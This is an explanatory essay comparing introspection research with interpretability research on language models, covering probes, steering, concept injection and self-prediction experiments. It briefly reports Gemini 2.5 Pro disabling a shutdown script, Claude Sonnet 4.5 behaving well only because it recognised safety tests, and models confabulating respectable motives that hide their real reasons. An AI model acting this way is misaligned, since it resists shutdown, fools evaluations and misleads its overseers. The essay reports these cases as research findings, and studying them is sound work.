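# Introspection research and interpretability: complements or substitutes?

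## The two kinds of research and what the question means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour from text and feedback. No programmer wrote the rules they follow, so nobody can look up why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers try to find out in two ways. Introspection research studies whether a model can describe its own internal states accurately. Interpretability research reads or changes those states from outside to explain what the model does. For a funder who cares about both, the question is whether progress in introspection makes a further pound spent on interpretability worth more (complements) or less (substitutes).

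Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours whatever answer its user hints at, which researchers call sycophancy. In an example adapted from Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), a doctor types in a patient's symptoms and adds that it is probably acid reflux, and the model diagnoses acid reflux. The auditor can ask the model whether the doctor's remark influenced the diagnosis, or look for signs of influence in the numbers the model computed while processing the remark. Rerunning the case without the remark would also help and requires neither method, but the auditor has to suspect that particular remark first.

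### What an auditor finds inside a model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds its result to it, so the list after layer 10 is the list after layer 9 plus layer 10's result. These numbers, called activations, change with every text, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the list at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

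A list of 10,000 numbers also marks a direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and many concepts seem to have their own direction. To find one, researchers record activations on prompts that involve the concept and subtract the activations on matched prompts that don't. The result is called a concept vector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2025) obtained one for "all caps" by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capitals. This method assumes that concepts lie along straight lines, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats as a useful approximation that fails in some settings.

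A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher collects cases where the model gave in to the user and cases where it did not, labels them, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that drop a correct answer after mild disagreement. In Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, a probe at layer 15 was right 99.6% of the time.

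That accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test for use, researchers steer the model. They add a multiple of a vector to its activations while it writes, and see whether its behaviour changes. Genadi and colleagues steered along the directions their probes had found. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, steering a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another) cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering the other main component of each layer, where probes also read the signal well, sometimes gave worse results than not steering at all.

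Probes require a researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a second network that learns a very large dictionary and uses it to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries. The largest one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, with only about 100 active at a time, by Chalmers's account. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half the entries seemed to have a readable meaning, though Claude itself supplied the interpretations.

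Reverse-engineering, the most ambitious kind of interpretability research, aims to break a model into parts that people understand and to work out how those parts connect. It takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, which is a large part of why people wonder whether asking the model questions could work instead.

### What counts as introspection

A self-report is the text a model produces when someone asks about its own states, reasons or tendencies. An auditor can get one by typing a single sentence. But models learn from a great deal of writing in which people explain themselves, so they can easily produce a fluent explanation whether or not it matches anything inside them. The diagnostic model might cite the patient's heartburn when the doctor's remark had determined its answer. That would be a confabulation, a plausible self-report that was not caused by the state it describes.

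A self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate, was caused by the state it describes, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier output. Accuracy alone is not enough. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but, as Lindsey points out, it may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting anything.

The condition about earlier output came out of a dispute. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, required only accuracy and a causal link. They described a model that seemed to pass because it could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, disagreed. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), they found that a model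 that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. The model inferred the temperature from the style of the sentence, which any reader could do.

Lindsey sets an even stricter requirement, that the model register the state before putting it into words. If a researcher stimulates the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may well answer "love" without having recognised anything about itself. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

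To score a self-report, a researcher needs ground truth, an independently known fact to compare it with. Experimenters usually create this fact by inserting a hint into the question or a concept vector into the model's activations. They then check whether the model mentions it. Interpretability tools also need ground truth. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained a probe to detect whether a line about a "reliable expert" who favours a wrong answer had swayed a model. The labels for this probe came from a test that requires no access to the model's internals. They ran each question with and without the line and compared the probability the model gave to the hinted answer. Across their three tasks, the probes were right on 83% to 91% of cases not used in training.

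Privileged access is a model's advantage in describing itself, compared with an outsider that has equal resources. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. For example, other people have to infer from someone's face or words that they are hungry, but the hungry person doesn't. Under Li's definition, a model has privileged access if it explains itself better than a second model can, when both get the same amount of training and computing and the second also sees the first one's inputs and outputs. If their resources weren't equal, the second model might do worse merely because it had less data.

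This affects what is worth paying for. If the outsider does just as well, self-reports may still be cheap and convenient, but the auditor could get the same information by having any capable model read the transcripts. The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' own explanations help predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations do, while the temperature experiments are evidence against this advantage. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

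Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text to reach an answer, not in response to a question about itself, so it isn't a self-report, though it is easy to mistake for one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately. They inserted lines into the reasoning of three models, such as one telling the model to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because he was human and it hated humans. With lines like this, across 50 such lists, the item that had almost always appeared turned up in only 8% to 26% of answers. When asked why it was missing, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the inserted reason 5.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. Typical replies gave a more respectable motive, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. Models acknowledged milder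 inserted reasons more often, and the third model, Qwen3-235B, did so 70.9% of the time.

Here the written reasoning drove the answer, but the later self-report didn't mention that reasoning. Written reasoning can also leave out what caused an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with hints that changed their answers. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) cautions that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still help produce the answer. Results about written reasoning therefore can't replace results about later self-reports, or the reverse.

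### Complements, substitutes and who is choosing

Two investments are complements if more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. If V(a, b) is the value of spending a on introspection research and b on interpretability research, the two are complements when ∂²V/∂a∂b is positive and substitutes when it is negative. The sign does not determine whether either investment is worthwhile in itself, and a funder may sensibly pay for both even if they are substitutes.

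In an invented example, a set of models has 100 hidden faults. An auditor can find 40 of them by asking the models and 30 by probing them. If the two methods succeed independently of each other, 12 faults are found by both, and the auditor finds 58 in all. Probing finds 30 faults by itself but adds only 18 when the auditor also asks, so the two are substitutes. If no fault is found by both methods, probing adds 30 whether or not the auditor also asks, and the cross-effect is zero.

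If value is a count of distinct faults found, and each tool finds what it would have found anyway, the sign can't be positive. It is zero when the tools catch entirely different faults. The tools are complements only if one makes the other's results worth more. Suppose the auditor's client won't act on a self-report until someone has confirmed it inside the model, and that such checks always succeed. Then asking alone is worth nothing, probing alone is worth 30, and the two together are worth 58. Interpretability now adds 58, where it used to add 30.

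The everyday sense of "complement" is looser than the one used here. Barez and colleagues write that self-reports work best as complements to other analyses. Someone could agree with them about using both tools and still think that more research of one kind makes further research of the other kind less valuable. But their reason suggests the opposite, since researchers can draw hypotheses from self-reports and then test them by intervening on the model's internals.

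Whether the two kinds of research are complements or substitutes also depends on who is choosing. An auditor chooses among tools that already exist. Substitution in use means that the auditor has less reason to run a probe if asking the model works well enough. A funder chooses which programmes to pay for, and so which tools will exist later. Substitution in research means that progress in one programme lowers the value of paying for the other, and it need not follow from substitution in use.

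In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran existing interpretability procedures on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained copies of that model to give the results in words. The copies were trained to say what kind of text activates a given direction in the model, and whether the output would change if a researcher swapped in activations from a different prompt. An auditor who trusts a trained copy can ask it these questions instead of running the procedures, so the two are substitutes in use. But the procedures supplied the answers for training, so this introspection research depended on interpretability research. The exception was a third question, whether deleting "Hint: B" from the input would change the model's answer, which researchers can check by rerunning the model without the hint.

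It is less clear how much interpretability such a programme needs, and for how long. Li and colleagues matched a simple look-up method using 0.8% of the training data, which suggests that the programme may need only a modest number of interpretability results. But Li warns that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour until the old explanations no longer hold, so that someone has to run the interpretability procedures again.

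### Where the disagreement lies

One view is that asking a model about itself can replace much reverse-engineering, because accurate answers in plain language would give people most of what they wanted from the slower method. A more sceptical view is that self-reports need to be checked with interpretability, because a confabulation can read exactly like a true report. A third view is that the two are becoming one method built around trained explainers, which are language models that learn to describe another model's activations, or their own, in plain language.

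These views differ on three questions. The first is whether reports track particular internal states or only register that something is odd. If a model can only notice an anomaly, an auditor still has to look inside it to find the cause. The second is whether anyone can check reports without looking inside the model. Rerunning the model is enough to check reports about planted hints, and if outside checks work as well for hidden goals or plans, the sceptics lose their main reason to expect a positive sign. The third is whether the two methods miss the same problems. If probes also miss the faults that questioning misses, a funder who pays for both gets little more coverage than one who pays for either alone.

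## The view that asking the model can replace much reverse-engineering

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed that people could ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of analysing its internals piece by piece. They reasoned that a model already uses its internal states to produce its behaviour, so it probably has much of what it needs to describe them. A human analyst or a second model would first have to learn to decode those states. If this worked, a developer could find a model's dangerous goals by questioning it before release.

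### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict properties of its own replies, which is much simpler than reporting its goals. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked the model what the second letter of its reply would be, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt itself in a separate conversation and compared its reply with its prediction.

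At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not trained on.

To test whether any model could learn to make these predictions from that much data, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first one's behaviour. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

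The fine-tuned models also gave fairly accurate probabilities for properties of their answers, even though each training example gave only the model's most likely answer. For example, a model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On questions about animal names, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while the error for cross-trained models was still 21.3.

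In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also shifted its answers to other prompts. The fine-tuning data included no hypothetical questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, which a memorised description of the old behaviour would not explain.

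The models did not beat the guessing baseline on harder questions about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models rely on self-simulation, in which a model works out its likely reply and then identifies the letter or other property it was asked about. A model may be able to do this for one word but not for a whole review. The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would give way to hints or to questions like "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

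Some commenters on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' forum post summarising the paper, doubted that even the successes involved introspection. They argued that a model asked for the third letter of the country it would name after "Laos, Peru, Fiji" could ignore the hypothetical, pick Honduras and give its third letter. That takes two steps of ordinary reasoning, much like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

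The researchers replied that models do badly on these questions before fine-tuning, so the models can't be treating them as mere rephrasings. They added that even a simulated answer can reveal something about a model, such as a tendency to choose the option that makes more money. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) agrees that self-simulation is a form of privileged access, because nobody can tell the model's likely reply from the prompt alone. But simulating a reply only shows what the model would do, not why. An auditor can find out what it would do by running the prompt, which is why Binder and colleagues themselves say their tasks have no practical use.

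### Self-knowledge or resemblance

If models are better at predicting models like themselves, each will predict itself best without any special access, because it resembles itself more than any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection to Binder's comparison, which used very different models.

They compared 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

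ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

To get the other measure, ΔMeta, Song and colleagues asked the model a question such as which sentence is better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. For every pair of models A and B, they correlated A's ΔMeta with B's ΔDirect. If A can introspect, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with another model's, even after allowing for how similar the two models are.

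They found no such effect. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The match with its own probabilities was also weak, with correlations never above 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

This doesn't overturn Binder's finding, because Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had also found that models do poorly without that training. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might have done better. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey takes a middle position: models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but the experiments don't show that a model is aware of how it processes anything.

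Resemblance may not matter much to an auditor, who has the model under test but rarely has its twin. The model may be the best available predictor of itself, whatever the reason. But introspection requires that a model's internal states cause its answers, and resemblance weakens the evidence that they do. If a twin's answers describe the model just as accurately, accuracy can't show that the model's states caused its own answers, because those states didn't cause the twin's. Grammar is also an unpromising place to look for self-knowledge, since all these models learned much the same grammar.

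### Reporting what drives a decision

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that could not be inferred from common sense or knowledge of similar models. They present "just asking" as a third way to study a model, alongside reverse-engineering and behavioural experiments.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height or floor area. The agent always chose the option with the higher total, Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the option's score on it. The training data included 50 choices by each agent but not the weights.

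Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they applied. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the applied ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The same models without fine-tuning gave answers that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense.

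Training the models on the correct weights for half the agents made their reports for the other half more accurate, raising the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement carried over to 100 new agents whose preferences had not been instilled, where the models relied on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. For these agents, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. They did not test whether the training helps beyond decisions of this form.

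*Can LLMs Introspect?* rates the study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. The fine-tuning that taught a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it to describe itself as choosing that way, without introspection.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to study their internals. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences, and only late in training. In one run, an early copy's choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. For a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who saw only the choices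 would have had little reason to trust one copy's reports more than the other's.

The later copy stored its preferences five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made them available to the parts of the model that produce descriptions. To test this, they took a 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to choose but not to report, and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. They also estimated how much each component of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not, which suggests that the same stored preferences produced both the choices and the accurate reports.

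That is some of the best evidence that an accurate report can be real introspection. But it doesn't support replacing interpretability research with asking the model, because in this case an interpretability finding pointed to a way of making self-reports more accurate.

These experiments also fall short of showing that asking can replace reverse-engineering, because the model's answers replaced only behavioural experiments. Researchers can learn the second letter of a model's reply by reading the reply, and can recover the weights it uses to choose between condos by running a regression on its choices. The explainer experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues come closer, because there a model's answers stood in for the results of interpretability procedures.

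### Li's case for introspective interpretability

Belinda Li, a co-author of those experiments, makes the broadest case for this approach in *Introspective Interpretability*. (One copy of the essay is dated 5 February 2024, but it discusses work from 2025, and its citation entry gives February 2026.) Li notes that most of the technology behind ChatGPT was already years old when a general chat interface brought it to the public. Li thinks interpretability could reach the public the same way if models could explain themselves in the conversations people already have with them.

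Part of the argument is that interpretability tools still answer a limited range of questions, mostly about models far smaller than those in commercial use. An AI agent can run the tools to save human effort, but it can work only as fast as they allow. A model that explains itself might answer a wider range of questions, including ones nobody trained it on, because it could combine what it has learned about itself with its other skills. People with no training in interpretability could also use it. The doctor who got the acid reflux diagnosis, for example, could ask a follow-up question in the same chat, without consulting a separate tool that might contradict the chatbot.

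Li also expects self-explanation to need less training data. An outside explainer has to learn another model's representations before it can describe them, whereas a model explaining itself can reuse mechanisms it already has. In the explainer experiments, self-explanation had its largest advantage when training data was scarce, which supports this prediction.

Li goes further and writes that introspective approaches "by definition dominate" those that rely on an outside explainer. This is true, but only because Li's definition of introspection includes privileged access. A model that explains itself less well than an outsider with the same resources therefore doesn't count as introspective, so no result could count against the claim. Li recognises that the real issue is whether models have privileged access on the questions people care about, and expects them to have it for many of these.

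The evidence for that is uneven. Li's example, the doctor whose remark sways the diagnosis, involves sycophancy, and there Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When the models were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting their behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and concluded that general capability mattered at least as much.

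*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the main recent result on the other side, found that self-explanations kept their advantage even over explanations from stronger outside models. But none of those outside models came from the same family as the model being explained, so the resemblance that worried Song and colleagues could account for some of the difference.

Models therefore seem to have privileged access on some narrow questions, such as those about short replies or the computations in the explainer experiments. The evidence mostly goes against privileged access to broad tendencies, which auditors usually care about more.

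Later work gives some encouragement to Li's hope for generality. Earlier attempts to train models to explain their behaviour mostly used planted hints, and what the models learned generalized poorly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on odd behaviour found in ordinary use. An AI agent finds a strange reply, edits the prompt and reruns the model to see which changes make the behaviour go away. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, down from 26.

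Models trained to predict the effects of such edits got better at it even on kinds of material they had not trained on, including planted hints. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the results were mixed. Open explanations are closer to what Li has in mind, and more useful, because they can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test.

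### The cost of the alternative

Asking also looks more attractive if reverse-engineering is slow and yields little. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, long written reasoning and many steps in complicated environments. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce a model's activations with significant errors, and the team sees no sign of those errors going away. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts also compensate, which makes the experiment's results harder to interpret.

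The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Nanda's favourite example of useful work used a much simpler method. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not misbehaved in a set of safety tests, because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers at Anthropic made a concept vector from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one not, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Asking the model might not have helped, since a model that recognises a test may well recognise an auditor's questions too.

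The Google DeepMind team advised researchers to begin with the simplest methods, including prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's chain of thought, but did not conclude that self-reports should replace reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first. After that, the model always complied. The post calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it need not stop. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disputes the pessimism about reverse-engineering, arguing that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how parts of a model work together.

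Less laborious ways of reading activations can also fail to help. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict, from a transcript, whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in plain language. It predicted no better with any of the three than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. However, the test excluded steering and other interventions, and the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

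All this is a reason to do less reverse-engineering, but it isn't evidence that the two kinds of research are substitutes, because Google DeepMind's reasons would hold just as well if no model could introspect.

The case for substitution in research would be stronger if introspection research didn't need interpretability, and to some extent it already doesn't. Binder, Plunkett, Karvonen and their colleagues all got their ground truth from models' behaviour, and Karvonen's investigations cost only one or two dollars each. But this works only for questions that can be checked against behaviour. Binder and colleagues hoped that models trained on easily checked questions would also truthfully answer ones that are hard to check, such as questions about their goals. Li doesn't expect introspection ever to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and would keep using interpretability tools to produce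 the answers models are trained on and to test what they report.

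## The view that self-reports need interpretability to check them

Sceptics about self-reports put far more weight than Li does on testing them with interpretability tools, so they expect progress in introspection to make interpretability more valuable.

Proponents of this view point out that models learn to sound introspective from the text they train on. Later training can make this worse, because developers reward helpful answers and a convincing explanation looks helpful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised an answer and then supplies a rationale for it.

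The wording of a report is therefore weak evidence of how the model produced it. Suppose the auditor asks the diagnostic model whether the doctor's remark about acid reflux swayed it, and the model answers "no". It might have drawn on its own states, or it might have given that answer because it was plausible. Asking again in different words can reveal that a model's reports are unreliable, since Barez and colleagues note that models sometimes contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question, or confirm whatever the question suggests. But consistent answers don't establish that the reports are reliable, because a model can repeat the same confabulation every time. The model's confidence isn't much help either, because models can give very confident explanations of computations they have never learned to analyse.

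So the auditor needs a way to examine the model's internal state without relying on the model's own account, and interpretability can provide one. If a model reports that a feature drove its answer, Barez and colleagues propose disabling the feature and seeing whether the answer changes. If it reports using a piece of information, they propose checking whether a probe can find that information in its activations. They also hold that a self-report can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, and that self-reports are even less reliable when the model has strong incentives to mislead.

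This argument shows that the auditor needs evidence from outside the conversation, but not necessarily from inside the model. Rerunning the case without the doctor's remark would also work. The case for interpretability is stronger when the report is about something that may never affect behaviour, such as a passing thought.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can't read a model's thoughts well enough to check its descriptions of them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey worked around this with concept injection, which involves putting a known thought into the model and asking whether it notices anything.

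The experiment begins with a concept vector for a word such as "dust". Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before its reply. Those activations reflect the word, but also everything else about the situation, such as the fact that someone has asked for information. To remove what all such requests have in common, Lindsey recorded the activations for 100 other words, from "desks" to "enigmas", and subtracted their average:

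v(dust) = h(dust) − (1/100) Σ h(w)

Here h(w) is the list of activations for the request about the word w. Lindsey built 50 vectors this way, for randomly chosen words including "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread".

To inject the thought, Lindsey added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + s · v(dust)

Lindsey tried injection strengths (s) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model, with 50 trials for each combination. The model does not detect an injection that is too weak, and if the injection is too strong, the concept dominates its output. For example, a model with "vegetables" injected too strongly may output a statement that fruits and vegetables are good for it. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with an injection about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at a strength of 2 or 4.

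The model first received a message from an interpretability researcher, who explained that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. The model was later asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, say that the model noticed an injected thought, and identify the right concept. It also had to mention noticing the thought before naming the concept, or at the same time.

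The order matters because the vector keeps acting as the model writes and can push the injected word into the reply. Once an out-of-place word appears, the model can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could. In one reply with "amphitheaters" injected, the model denied any injected thought, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", called this odd and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey counted replies like this as failures. If the model says yes before the word appears, its text so far contains no clue, so the information must have come from its activations.

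Using a language model as the grader adds some uncertainty, but later work did not need one. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

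### Lindsey's four criteria

The scoring rules follow from Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness. The first three require that a report be accurate, depend on the state it describes (grounding) and not be inferred from the model's earlier output (internality). The fourth, metacognitive representation, is stricter and requires the model to register the state before or while putting it into words.

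Naming the right concept tests accuracy. Comparing trials with and without an injection tests grounding, and the rule about order tests internality. Lindsey did not directly show that the fourth criterion was met and calls this an important limitation.

The indirect evidence for it comes from the form of the question. Pushing a model towards "dust" can make it say "dust", but it is less obvious why that would make it say yes when asked whether it has noticed an injected thought. To do that, the model must have registered something about its own state, though perhaps only that the state is unusual in this context. Zou and colleagues note that critics read the results as generic anomaly detection. Lindsey agrees that noticing the injection is the part that needs explaining. Once a model has said yes, it isn't surprising that it names the concept, since steered models tend to talk about whatever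 researchers steer them towards.

### What the models noticed

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as calling the experiments "kind of on hard mode", since models never encounter anything like them in training. Results also depended on how Anthropic had trained the models after their initial training on text. Models without that later training had a success rate no higher than their false alarm rate, and some versions trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there.

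Lindsey tested some more mundane explanations for the successes. One was that the vectors make a model say yes to everything. Lindsey injected them while asking questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say yes more often. Another was that the vector inclines the model to talk about the concept, and saying yes is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

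Random vectors had a weaker effect. The model detected none of them until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that size it detected only 9%.

In one experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of 50 trials with a concept injected, up from 20% without one, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept itself. With "memories" injected, for example, the model mentioned "different textures of remembering". This may be the result that matters most to an auditor, because an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't tell it what to look for, and will often have to ask questions more like this one than like the original prompt.

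Even successful replies contain a lot that nobody can verify. When researchers injected "algorithms" into Opus 4.1, it named algorithms and then compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment supports the model's claim that it detected something and its identification of algorithms, but the comparison may be a confabulation. A single reply can therefore mix true and invented reports, and its style doesn't show which is which.

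By these numbers, a yes is also much stronger evidence than a no. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. If researchers inject a thought in half of all trials and the model correctly detects 20% of the injections, then at least 87% of its reports of an injected thought are genuine. When the model reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection only falls from 50% to 44%, which fits the warning by Barez and colleagues that self-reports can't establish that something is absent. If only 1 case in 100 involved an injected thought, a false-alarm rate of 3% would make just 6% of the reports genuine, so an auditor looking for something rare would need far more than 100 control trials.

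*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists replications of the basic finding in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that answers still carried information about the injected concept when researchers removed the vector before asking about the concept.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

Concept vectors come from a model's response to text, so a model might mistake an injected thought for something it had read. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" while the model read an unrelated sentence. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind in one version of the trial and asked it to repeat the sentence in another, accepting only an exact copy. All nine Claude models did both well above chance, so they could report the thought without losing track of the text. The two Opus 4 models did best, but they did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

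In a third experiment, Lindsey tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then wrote an unrelated answer, "bread", as the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey repeated the conversation and injected the "bread" vector while the model processed the original sentence, the model often said it had meant to say "bread". Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled word. The model had apparently checked its answer against a record of what it had been about to say.

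This is good evidence that an internal state can cause a report. The model also confabulated, making up a reason why bread had come to mind. Someone who read only the conversation would have seen the model claim the word as its own and explain it, and could not have known that a researcher had supplied both the word and the intention to say it.

In this experiment, injection worked best in Opus 4.1 at a layer just over halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments had no effect. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of introspection. If so, passing a test on injected thoughts doesn't show that a model's reports about its intentions are reliable, and researchers would need to test each kind of introspection separately.

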